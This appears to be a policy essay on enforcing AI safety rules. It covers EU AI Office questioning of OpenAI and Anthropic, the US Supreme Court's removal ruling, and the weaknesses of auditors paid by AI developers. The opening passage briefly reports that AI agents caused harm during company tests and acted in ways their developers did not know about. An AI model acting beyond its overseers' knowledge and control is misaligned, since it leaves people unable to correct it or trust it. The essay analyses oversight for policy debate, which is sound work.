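By November all the companies had answered, but the Commission still did not know enough. On November 6 it asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, which of them were in Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed since (DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*). Virkkunen said both firms had filed the incident reports the Act requires. But she told reporters in Lisbon that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and that the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)).

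That admission exposes a weakness in the procedure. An information request can uncover only what a company already knows. To find what the company has missed, the Office would need to test models itself. The Commission is building secure test environments for this purpose and has discussed them with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

On December 4, the Cypriot news agency ΚΥΠΕ relayed a Bloomberg report that Anthropic and OpenAI were expected to face EU investigations over the summer's incidents (*Στο μικροσκόπιο ερευνών Κομισιόν οι Anthropic και OpenAI*, 2026). By then the Commission had not announced any fine under the rules for general-purpose models, or any evaluation or recall of a model. It was still on the second step of the procedure more than three months after the first requests.

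This pace is slow for an industry that releases new models every few weeks, but the Commission is using these powers for the first time and must be able to defend any decision in court. The requests have also produced answers to similar questions from most of the world's leading developers, which no single lawsuit could do.

The companies may also have a legal defense. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reported that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the agent incidents. One plausible reason is that the duties apply to developers that have placed a model on the EU market, while the agents caused harm during the companies' own tests. If the Act does not cover models before release, the Office's broad rights of access will be of little use for systems that a laboratory runs only internally.

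### An office inside a political body

Article 70 of the AI Act requires national authorities to exercise their powers independently, impartially and without bias. The AI Office, by contrast, has no separate status. Under Article 3(47), which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92* reproduces, the Office is a "function" of the Commission, and every reference to it in the Act means the Commission.

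The EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from any government. But the Commission also proposes laws, promotes European industry and negotiates trade agreements, and its members normally take major decisions together. The commissioner for trade can therefore have a say in whether to punish an American AI company while trying to persuade the US government to lower tariffs. A national authority that had to act independently could not properly let concern for steel exports affect its response to a safety breach.

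The policy analyst Anton Leicht, whom Schwab and colleagues cite, considers the EU's enforcement against frontier developers politically fragile. Some European civil society organizations evidently share his concern, since in November they urged EU leaders to back full enforcement (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

The Commission has been willing to fine large online platforms, most of them American, despite loud objections from the US government. In April 2025, while President Trump was threatening tariffs over foreign digital rules, it fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million under the Digital Markets Act, a law on fair competition between platforms and the businesses that depend on them. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, which deals with illegal content and other online risks. In July 2026 it imposed fines totaling €890 million on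 Google under the Digital Markets Act, according to etailment.

The Commission has also kept opening cases despite American pressure. In January 2026 it began a formal investigation of X after the company's Grok tool produced sexualized images, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). On December 2 it questioned Google, Apple and Meta about apps that create fake nude images (The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026)).

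Pressure from Washington may still have affected the timing and severity of enforcement. In early September 2025 the Commission held back a fine on Google over its advertising business, reportedly after the trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, objected. It imposed the €2.95 billion fine a few days later. That case fell under ordinary competition law, but it shows how trade policy can affect a decision about one company. The fines on Apple and Meta were also well below 1% of the companies' annual turnover, though the law allows up to 10%. The Commission may have been cautious because of Washington, or because the law was new and the breaches short. Outsiders can't tell which, and an enforcer with a reputation for independence would face that question less often.

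In November 2025 Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, openly linked lower tariffs on European steel and aluminum to looser digital rules. The Commission has consistently answered that the EU has a sovereign right to regulate its own market, that its rules apply equally to companies from every country, and that they are not negotiable in trade talks. In September 2026 its spokesman said the Commission would enforce the AI Act in full.

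Political pressure can also work through legislation. The amendments of July 2026 postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but did not change the start date for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models. Elected governments and members of Parliament approved the delay in public, which makes it easier to accept than a fine reduced in private.

### Parliament's control, and the case for a separate agency

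Defenders of the present arrangement say that political control is a strength. Withdrawing a widely used AI model would affect hospitals, schools and businesses across a union of about 450 million people. It would also require a judgment about how much risk is acceptable, and on the democratic view experts have no special right to make that judgment. The European Parliament approves each new Commission and can dismiss it by a two-thirds vote. Its members can also call Virkkunen before a committee to explain why she has or has not acted, whereas they could do much less about the head of a fully independent agency.

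Parliament's power to dismiss the Commission is a weak check on the AI Office. Parliament can dismiss only the whole Commission, not one commissioner, and few members would do that over a single AI case. A vote on the Commission also covers farming, migration, defense and everything else it does, much as an election for governor, in Besley and Coate's account, combines electricity prices with many other issues. Parliament's hearings and written questions probably matter more, but they work only if members can find out what the Office knows, and much of that information is confidential.

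In its June 2023 position on the AI Act, the European Parliament proposed making the AI Office an independent EU body with its own legal personality. But the office's tasks would mainly have been support and coordination, and the final law put the enforcement powers inside the Commission instead.

A separate agency with power to fine would face a legal obstacle. Since its *Meroni* judgment of 1958, the Court of Justice has limited how far EU institutions can hand wide discretion to other bodies. An EU agency can still fine companies if its discretion is narrow enough. The European Securities and Markets Authority supervises and fines credit rating agencies under detailed rules on what counts as a breach and how to set the penalty. Duties to assess and reduce "systemic risks" leave far more to judgment, so an AI agency with the same powers would be easier to challenge.

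A narrower reform would separate technical findings from the political decision. An independent agency could test models and publish whether a developer had met its duties, while the Commission decided on fines and withdrawals. Commissioners could still treat a company leniently for the sake of a trade deal, but they would have to explain why they had set aside a public finding. Even the Scientific Panel's warnings don't currently provide this check, because Article 90 doesn't require anyone to publish them.

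## How a regulator is made independent, and the US ruling against it

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, so it is exposed to the Commission's other concerns. Lawmakers who want to shield a regulator from such pressure usually set it up as a separate body and limit politicians' power over its leaders.

The standard American example of an independent regulator is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which Congress created in 1914 and which now enforces about 80 laws on competition and consumer protection. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026) explains that the FTC's five commissioners serve staggered seven-year terms and that no more than three can belong to the same party. The FTC's statute lets the President dismiss a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The US Supreme Court struck down this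 limit on dismissal on June 29, 2026, and its reasoning would cover almost any federal agency Congress might create to enforce AI safety duties.

### Protection from politicians and from firms

Fixed terms let an official plan beyond the next election, and staggering them stops a new president from replacing a whole board at once. How much this helps depends on the number of seats and the length of the terms. The FTC has five seats with seven-year terms, so a president fills about three in four years, a majority. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, has seven governors with 14-year terms, so a president normally fills only two in the same period.

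A rule that an official can be removed only for cause protects her if she makes an unpopular decision partway through her term. Without that rule, she can be removed before her term ends. But the rule does nothing to keep her independent of the industry, and it can keep an official in office who favors the firms she regulates.

Party balance limits what one party can do alone. It also puts a likely dissenter on the commission, where she can see the files and publish her objections. It is a weak defense against influence from firms, since commissioners from both parties may have worked for the industry or hope to.

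A regulator's independence also depends on its funding, because politicians who cannot dismiss its leaders can still cut its budget. The Federal Reserve avoids this by paying its costs from its own earnings, mainly interest. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, raises most of its budget from fees on the companies it oversees, though Congress still decides how much it may spend. But if five AI developers each paid 20% of a regulator's budget in fees, the regulator would have a financial reason to keep all five in business.

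An agency also needs its own lawyers, because if it has to ask the Justice Department to sue, the President's appointees can stop a case before it reaches a judge. The FTC can bring many cases itself, but when it wants a civil penalty it must usually offer the case to the Justice Department first and wait up to 45 days. In February 2025 President Trump weakened the protection that in-house lawyers give, with an executive order that made his and the attorney general's interpretations of the law binding on independent agencies.

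Limits on moving to industry are meant to protect a regulator's independence from the firms it oversees. A Federal Reserve governor who leaves early cannot work for a Federal Reserve member bank for two years, while one who serves a full term can do so immediately. A similar rule for AI would make it harder for a laboratory to hire away an official during an investigation. It would also make recruitment harder, because many people who can test a frontier model could earn far more at the companies the rule would restrict them from joining.

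Most of these devices protect a regulator from politicians, but few protect it much from capture. This gap is serious because in Maskin and Tirole's model, a protected official who has been captured can do worse than an elected one.

### Trump v. Slaughter

In March 2025 Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities and that the Constitution let him remove them. He did not accuse either of neglect or misconduct. Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts, which considered themselves bound by *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, a 1935 decision that had upheld the same limits on removing FTC commissioners.

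That case began when President Franklin Roosevelt dismissed William Humphrey, a conservative commissioner who opposed his policies. The justices ruled unanimously for Humphrey's estate. They reasoned that the FTC did not use the President's power, because it helped Congress by filling in the details of a law and helped the courts by hearing cases.

Humphrey's case became the leading precedent for protecting regulators from politicians, but he was hardly the neutral expert that supporters of independent agencies had in mind, and his independence from industry was doubtful. Justice Neil Gorsuch, concurring in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), points to Humphrey's loyalty to the Republican Party and his close ties to the lumber industry, which the FTC had recently investigated.

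Six justices ruled against Slaughter, and Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for the majority. Roberts argued that the Constitution gives the executive power to one President and requires him to see that the laws are carried out. The President can't do that alone, so other officials use his power on his behalf, and he can answer for what they do only if he can remove those he no longer trusts. Roberts found support in the debates of the first Congress in 1789 and in *Myers v. United States*, a 1926 ruling on the dismissal of a postmaster.

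The Supreme Court held that the FTC uses executive power, because it writes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues them in federal court. The for-cause rule was therefore unconstitutional, and the majority overruled what was left of *Humphrey's Executor*.

A strong AI regulator would do the same three things: write rules on safety testing, decide whether a laboratory had followed them, and take the laboratory to court if it had not. Congress could still put five members in charge for seven-year terms, but the President could dismiss any of them the day after they voted to act against a company he favored.

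Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson. She argued that the Constitution does not mention the removal of officials like Slaughter, and that Congress and presidents of both parties had created agencies with this protection since 1887. She also thought the majority had considered only accountability to the President, when stability and impartiality matter too.

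Sotomayor's practical objection is that the other protections depend on protection from dismissal. Without it, a president can defeat a party-balance rule by dismissing every member from the other party, and can cut a long term short at any time. When the Supreme Court ruled, the FTC had only two commissioners left, both Republicans. She expected the same to become possible at dozens of other bodies, including the NRC and the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents.

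Gorsuch agreed with the result but shared some of her concern. Congress gave these agencies broad powers to make rules and decide disputes when it believed the President would not control them, but he now does. Congress could take the powers back, but the President would probably veto such a law, and overriding a veto requires a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

### The exception for the Federal Reserve

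On the same day, the justices protected one agency, the Federal Reserve, from the new rule. Trump had tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, one of its governors, over allegations that she had committed mortgage fraud before taking office. In *Trump v. Cook*, a 5–4 majority let her stay in office while she challenged her dismissal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026). The Court held that the President must have a serious reason to dismiss a governor and must first give her notice and a chance to reply. It didn't decide whether the allegations were true or would be reason enough.

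The majority justified the exception on historical grounds. The First and Second Banks of the United States, founded in 1791 and 1816, managed the currency largely outside presidential control, and the Court treated the Federal Reserve as their successor. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had joined the majority in *Slaughter*, saw a serious tension between the two decisions. Sotomayor asked why the founders' fear of political interference should protect monetary policy and nothing else.

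An AI regulator could not easily claim this exception, because no early American body did similar work. But the public reason for the exception applies to AI in much the same way. A president can gain before an election from cheap credit or from the early release of a popular AI model, and in both cases the harm may come later. If independence depended on that problem rather than on historical precedent, an AI safety regulator would have a strong claim to it.

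The justices did not decide whether Congress can protect the judges of specialized bodies such as the Tax Court from removal without cause. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) says it is also unclear how the ruling affects ordinary civil servants and "inferior officers", who work under a senior official. Earlier cases had allowed Congress to protect inferior officers whose duties were limited and who did not make policy.

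The ruling might leave room for a narrower kind of AI agency. The majority repeated an older distinction between the power to enforce a law and the power to investigate and inform. A federal laboratory that tested models and published the results, but could not write rules, fine companies or sue them, would have a better chance than a full regulator of keeping an independent director. It would resemble the evaluators that Maskin and Tirole recommend. But if the laboratory could force a developer to hand over a model, a court might decide that it was enforcing the law.

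### Does control by the President make a regulator accountable?

Roberts's opinion relies on the theory that voters control regulators by choosing the President, who controls the regulators. When officials use power badly, people know "whom to blame—and whom to fire." The argument goes back to Alexander Hamilton, who warned that when several people share executive power, each can blame the others.

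Much of this is true. Few Americans could name an FTC commissioner, and under the old rule a commissioner could obstruct an elected president's policy for years. Agencies independent of the President were also still subject to politics. The Supreme Court quotes a 2001 article by Elena Kagan, then a law professor, which observed that shielding an agency from the President tends to increase Congress's influence over it. Unlike the President, who answers to the whole country, a committee chair who pressures an agency answers only to the voters of one state or district.

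The theory works less well for individual enforcement decisions. A second-term president cannot run again, so voters can punish only his party. Even in a first term, people vote on the economy, immigration and many issues other than AI, the bundling problem that Besley and Coate describe.

Voters also need to know what happened. They will hear about it if the President dismisses a commissioner, but probably not if she quietly drops a case to avoid dismissal. Secret standards make the problem worse. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), claims that the Trump administration regularly prevents the release of frontier models on unspecified criteria. If so, voters know the President is responsible but cannot tell whether he deserves blame.

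At-will removal can also eliminate the accuracy gained by having several commissioners decide. Suppose that each of five commissioners would be right about a technical question 75% of the time and that their errors were unrelated. A majority of them would then be right about 90% of the time. If all five instead followed a president who was right 75% of the time, the commission would be right only 75% of the time. Real commissioners share advisers and assumptions, so the gain from having five of them would be smaller than in this example.

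The old arrangement also gave voters more influence than the majority acknowledges. Sotomayor points out that the FTC's priorities changed noticeably from one administration to the next even while its members were protected from removal at will, partly because the President chose the chair and could influence the budget. Gibson Dunn now expects larger swings in policy when the presidency changes hands. A laboratory facing an unwelcome safety rule may then wait for the next election rather than pay to comply.

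Congress could once let politicians set the acceptable level of risk and have protected officials handle individual cases. The ruling ends that option when those officials also enforce the law.

### What Congress can still use

Congress still designs federal agencies. The Congressional Research Service lists several ways Congress could limit a president's influence over them, but each would make the agency slower.

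| Tool | How it limits the President | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|
| Senate consent | He has to nominate someone whom a majority of senators will accept | The post may stay empty for months |
| Quorum | The board cannot act if he dismisses too many of its members | Dismissals or a Senate delay can stop all enforcement |
| Supermajority vote | His party's members need at least one vote from the other side | One member can block an urgent decision |
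| Procedural rules | Officials must gather evidence, hear objections and explain their decisions | Every rule or case takes longer |

Quorum and supermajority rules would together prevent a commission from acting if a president dismissed too many of its members. Suppose an AI commission had five members, at most three of them from the President's party, and needed four votes to act. The President could dismiss both members from the other party, but the remaining three could not act. This would discourage a president who wanted to use the commission against a company, but it would help one who wanted to leave the companies alone.

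This is a serious weakness for AI safety, because a regulator that does nothing can be as dangerous as one that acts unfairly. Congress could reverse this effect by banning the release of a frontier model until the regulator approved it. An idle commission would then hold up every new model, giving companies a strong reason to press the President to keep it working. Such a law would be far stricter than any American AI law now in force, and a vacancy could delay a safe and useful product.

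Besides slowing an agency down, procedural rules can make the President's influence over it public, even if he still gets his way. For example, a statute could require the regulator's technical staff to publish their findings before its leaders decide a case, and require the leaders to explain any disagreement. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned Congress's power to set general procedures for agencies.

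### Why the ruling stops at the federal government

*Slaughter* interprets Article II of the US Constitution, which covers only the federal executive. Many state constitutions deliberately divide executive power. California's governor appoints the members of the state's Public Utilities Commission for six-year terms but cannot dismiss them. Only the legislature can remove them, by a two-thirds vote in each chamber, for incompetence, neglect of duty or corruption. California could protect the members of a state AI safety commission similarly, unless a federal law displaced the state's rules.

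New York has not done this for the RAISE Act's office in the Department of Financial Services, whose head the governor appoints with the state senate's consent. The state could make the office more independent, since the limits in *Slaughter* don't apply to states.

European law can require that a regulator be protected from early dismissal, a protection American law now forbids. In 2012 Hungary reorganized its data protection authority and ended the supervisor's six-year term more than two years early. The EU Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that this broke EU law, because a supervisor who fears early dismissal may start obeying the government. The US Supreme Court majority rejected the same argument from Justice Sotomayor because, in its view, a federal regulator is supposed to obey the President.

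### AI regulators under the President's control

Under the FRONTIER Act, an Under Secretary for AI Security would write the minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks, license the private bodies that verify them, and receive incident reports and unredacted documents. The Under Secretary would also advise the Commerce Secretary on emergency orders to suspend a model. Most of the rules would be due within 180 days.

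The bill gives the Under Secretary almost none of the protection that remains available. It omits the simplest check on the list, Senate confirmation, and lets the Commerce Secretary make the appointment alone. The President nominates the department's other under secretaries, and the Senate must confirm them. Because the Under Secretary would work under the Commerce Secretary, Congress could try to protect the Under Secretary from removal as an inferior officer. But the earlier cases allowed this only for officials who did not make policy, and the Under Secretary would write the main rules for the industry.

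The planned office would also be short of money and staff. An earlier draft from June 2026 would have given a permanent legal basis to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, and authorized $100 million a year for it until 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. It would also have allowed technical experts to be paid more than normal government salaries. The sponsors later split that draft into separate bills (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The FRONTIER Act authorizes no budget for the Under Secretary, has no special hiring rules and allows only limited fees. An office like that would have to rely on the industry for much of its expertise, and regulatory capture often starts that way.

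ARI instead proposes that government examiners with dedicated funding and hiring authority test frontier models. A permanent team would inspect each developer's safety practices, following the example of the Federal Reserve, which continuously supervises the largest banks. Private verifiers could help only once there were enough of them to resist capture, and the government would always carry out some examinations itself.

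The plan guards well against dependence on the firms but less convincingly against dependence on the President, because it suggests that the examiners could work in a national laboratory or under the Commerce Department's leadership. Copying the Federal Reserve's methods would not give the examiners the legal protection that its governors have. The plan does limit political control in one way, by barring regulators from ever lowering safety standards below a level already set.

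On September 30, 2026, an official confirmed to Reuters that the FTC was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Axios reported that the investigation had been under way for weeks. The FTC doesn't enforce a specific AI safety law, but it can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, which might include breaking a published safety promise.

Since *Slaughter*, the President can stop that investigation, widen it or direct it at a company he dislikes, and he can dismiss any commissioner who objects. There is no public evidence that he has done any of this. But if the FTC closes its case against one laboratory and sues another, outsiders will have no easy way to tell whether it did so because of the evidence or because of the President, so the commission would face suspicion even if it behaved perfectly.

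On October 4 Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo. The appointment fits Roberts's theory well in one respect, because one official reports to one President and voters can see who is in charge. Clayton can also draw on classified information that an ordinary regulator may never receive. But intelligence agencies do most of their work in secret, so voters may struggle to judge his performance. The President can also replace him at any time.

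### Evidence that independence works

In *Political Independence, Accountability, and the Quality of Regulatory Decision-Making* (2018), Christel Koop and Chris Hanretty used expert ratings to compare the quality of work by national competition authorities, which review mergers and punish cartels. Authorities with more formal independence from politicians were rated higher. Formal duties to account to politicians, such as reporting requirements, had no clear effect.

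This is useful evidence against the idea that independent regulators become careless when politicians cannot control them, but the experts who rate these authorities may prefer independent ones, and countries that grant independence may also have better courts and better-trained officials. Competition authorities also publish reasoned decisions that many outside lawyers and economists can check. A regulator that handled confidential safety tests would get much less of that scrutiny.

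Japan's nuclear regulation is a closer comparison, since nuclear accidents, like AI catastrophes, are rare and severe. Before 2011 the country's nuclear safety agency belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted nuclear power. In 2000 a former inspector reported that the power company Tepco had hidden damage at one of its reactors. Officials gave his name to Tepco and told the company to inspect its own plants.

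In March 2011 a tsunami flooded Tepco's Fukushima Daiichi plant and three reactors melted down. A commission set up by Japan's parliament called the accident man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and Tepco. It found that Tepco and the regulators had known since at least 2006 that a large tsunami could cut off all power to the plant, but the regulators did not make Tepco fix the problem.

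In 2012 Japan created the Nuclear Regulation Authority, separate from the industry ministry. Parliament must approve its five members, who serve five-year terms, and the law generally bars its staff from moving back to ministries that promote nuclear power. The authority has been much tougher than its predecessor. In 2021 it stopped Tepco from operating its largest plant because of security failures. In 2024 it refused permission to restart a reactor at Tsuruga because the authority couldn't rule out an active fault underneath, the first refusal under the new rules.

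Independence has slowed the restart of reactors. Japan had 54 before the accident, and only 14 had restarted by the end of 2024, though lawsuits and local opposition caused part of the delay. The effect of independence is also hard to separate from the effect of the disaster, which would have made any regulator more careful. Politics still influenced the regulator. When the term of Kunihiko Shimazaki, a seismologist known for his strictness, ended in 2014, the government replaced him with a nuclear engineer who had received money from the industry.

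The United States separated the promotion of nuclear power from its regulation much earlier. In 1974 Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had done both, and gave the safety work to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC's five commissioners served fixed terms, were balanced by party, and were protected from dismissal without cause. On June 13, 2025, a year before the *Slaughter* ruling, Trump dismissed one of them, Christopher Hanson, who said that the President had given no cause. A White House spokeswoman said that organizations work better when their leaders are "rowing in the same direction."

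Three weeks earlier, Trump had ordered the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. An elected president is entitled to want more nuclear power, and the commission had a reputation for being slow. But the remaining commissioners now had to judge the safety of those reactors knowing that he might dismiss them for refusing a license. This doesn't show that American reactors have become more dangerous, but serious accidents are so rare that the commission could lower its standards for years before the public saw any result.

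## Auditors paid by the firms they check

Even an independent regulator can fail if it never learns that a company broke the rules. If an AI developer skips a test for biological weapons risks on a model it uses only internally, a regulator, attorney general or legislative committee will hear of it only from someone with access to the company's staff and records.

The developer's own reports are the easiest source of information but a weak one. The company decides what goes into them, and it can't report what it has failed to notice, as the European Commission found when it questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents. Employees may know more, but they risk their careers by speaking up, and lawmakers can't count on one coming forward every year. Government examiners could check developers if governments could hire enough of them.

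Recent laws have turned to private auditors, who inspect developers on a regular schedule. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from making companies document how they manage risk to making them demonstrate that their processes work. Under nearly all of these laws, the developer chooses and pays the auditor.

### Who hires and who can remove the auditor

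Illinois was the first state to require outside audits of AI developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Under SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a developer with annual revenue above $500 million must hire an auditor every year starting January 1, 2028. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make the fee depend on the result. The auditor can see whatever she reasonably needs, but the developer can require her to read it on its premises and can restrict her notes.

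Under the Illinois act, the auditor delivers her report to the developer, which then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. The state's attorney general and emergency management agency also receive the redacted copy, but the act gives them no express right to the full report. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

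California has set rules for auditors without requiring any developer to hire one. Under SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 9, 2026, the state's Government Operations Agency has until January 2028 to set criteria for designating expert auditors as independent verification organizations (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The developer may pay them at market rates. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes the system as voluntary.

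Under an early draft of SB 813, the attorney general would have chosen the certifying bodies, and courts would have presumed that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless an injured person proved otherwise (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). A certificate could have saved a company from a very expensive judgment, so companies would have had a strong reason to seek one and would have looked for the body most likely to grant it. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but doesn't decide the outcome.

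The second law, set out in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), creates a public register of auditors. From January 2029, auditors must register before selling audits of compliance with California's AI laws. They may not check their own work or assign anyone who held a relevant job at the developer in the previous 12 months. Anyone can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the register after giving the auditor a chance to respond. Earlier drafts also barred auditors from taking a job with the developer for a year after the audit. The final version bans job talks only during the audit, so an auditor could sign a favorable report and then immediately apply for a job with the developer.

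The federal FRONTIER Act would require two kinds of private checks. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would need a yearly compliance audit much like the one in Illinois. Those above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also have to hire a verification organization licensed by the Commerce Department. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, notes that each developer would choose its own verifier. The bill sets no minimum contract term and doesn't require the government's consent before a developer replaces its verifier, though later regulations might.

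President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. It has no legal force. The companies promised internal controls on their models, an internal team to check those controls, an independent external auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee all three. Trump told reporters that AI firms should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord does not provide for a government-appointed auditor or a common testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out.

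| Arrangement | Who chooses | Who pays | Who licenses | Who can remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer | Developer | Nobody | Developer |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Developer, if it wants an audit | Developer | State agency registers auditors and designates verifiers | Developer; the agency can also end a registration or designation |
| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | Developer | Developer | Nobody | Developer |
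| FRONTIER Act, verification | Developer, from licensed bodies | Developer | Commerce Department | Developer; the department can also revoke the license |
| White House Accord | Company | Not stated, presumably the company | Nobody | Company |

### Following a framework and having a good one

Suppose a developer's safety framework promises to test every new model's knowledge of biological weapons with 50 multiple-choice questions. A compliance auditor checks whether the developer ran the test and acted on the results as promised. She would catch a developer that skipped the test to meet a launch date, but she would pass one that kept its promise, even if the questions were too easy to reveal a dangerous model.

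Judging whether the test is good enough is a separate and much harder job, and neither the Illinois audit nor the one in the accord includes it. The Illinois auditor reports only whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the act, which lets developers set their own risk thresholds. The accord's external auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), but the company decides what the controls are meant to do.

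Only the FRONTIER Act would require a private body to judge adequacy. Its verifier would report at least every six months, to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time, so the developer couldn't soften the findings first. The developer would have 14 days to say how it would fix any weakness, and the verifier would then have seven days to say whether the proposed fix is enough. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

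The follow-up to the verifier's findings is weaker. The U.S. House of Representatives text penalizes a developer for failing to hire a verifier, refusing access, failing to respond or misrepresenting what it has done. It sets no specific penalty for not fixing a weakness after the verifier finds the safeguards inadequate. Unless the danger is imminent, the main sanction may be the embarrassment of a published report, which the developer can redact.

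The bill's standard also gives the verifier wide discretion. Safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model brings benefits worth $2 billion a year and could cause a disaster costing $1 trillion. A verifier who puts the yearly chance of disaster at one in 1,000 expects a loss of $1 billion and approves the safeguards. Another who puts it at one in 200 expects a loss of $5 billion and rejects them. Both estimates may be honest, but the developer can ask verifiers about their methods before choosing one. The bill also lets the verifier decide how to weigh deaths against commercial benefits, a question that, on the democratic view, belongs to elected lawmakers.

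### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on what happens when firms pay their own auditors comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. The state required heavily polluting plants to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions. Its pollution regulator licensed the auditors, but the plants chose and paid them.

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested an alternative over two years at 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned 233 plants to a reformed system and left the rest under the old one.

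In the reformed group, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a flat fee from a central fund. Engineers then visited some plants without warning to repeat the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings matched the engineers'.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke, when the true figure was 59%. Suspiciously many of their readings fell just below the limit. Under the reformed system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement didn't come simply from hiring more honest people.

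The plants' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the usual spread between plants. The worst polluters made most of the cuts. They had the strongest reason to, because the regulator tended to reserve its heaviest penalties, including closure, for extreme violations. Accurate audits therefore helped partly because they went to a regulator with the power to punish polluters.

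None of the AI laws includes the experiment's two central changes, random assignment and payment from a common fund. Illinois, SB 813 and the FRONTIER Act's rules for compliance audits all forbid fees that depend on the result, but a developer unhappy with the result can still hire someone else the next year. If six developers buy verification, a verifier with two of them as clients could lose half its income by offending either one.

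These schemes include little rechecking of auditors' work. The FRONTIER Act would allow but not require the Commerce Department to order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" a verifier's findings, and another private verifier might carry it out. California's agency may investigate an auditor after a complaint. Neither Illinois nor the accord provides for repeat audits.

The closest equivalent to Gujarat's reward for accuracy is the FRONTIER Act's rule on revoking a verifier's license. The department would have to revoke the license if a model the verifier had passed turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had spotted the problem and recommended a sufficient fix. This would punish leniency, but it might also encourage verifiers to protect themselves with long lists of recommendations. And since catastrophes are rare, a careless verifier could keep its license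 for years.

The experiment is stronger evidence for reforming audits that check compliance than for reforming those that judge whether safety measures are adequate. An engineer can measure the same chimney again and compare the two readings, and an inspector can likewise check whether an AI company ran a test it promised. But when two experts disagree about whether that test was good enough, a third opinion may not show who was right. The researchers also introduced most of their changes together, so a government that copied only one couldn't count on the same result.

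### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

American aviation regulators went further than any of these AI laws by letting a manufacturer's own employees do much of the checking. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long delegated work because it can't employ enough engineers to examine every part of a new aircraft. From 2009, Boeing chose the staff who acted on the FAA's behalf, and they reported to Boeing managers. About 1,500 Boeing employees worked in this system, and the FAA office overseeing them had about 45.

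The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without any action by the pilots. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. During development, Boeing let the software move the tail about four times as far as first planned and made it work at lower speeds. The FAA officials who decided on pilot training didn't know it now worked at lower speeds, and agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

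On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the crash killed 189 people. The same thing happened on an Ethiopian Airlines flight on March 10, 2019, and that crash killed 157 people.

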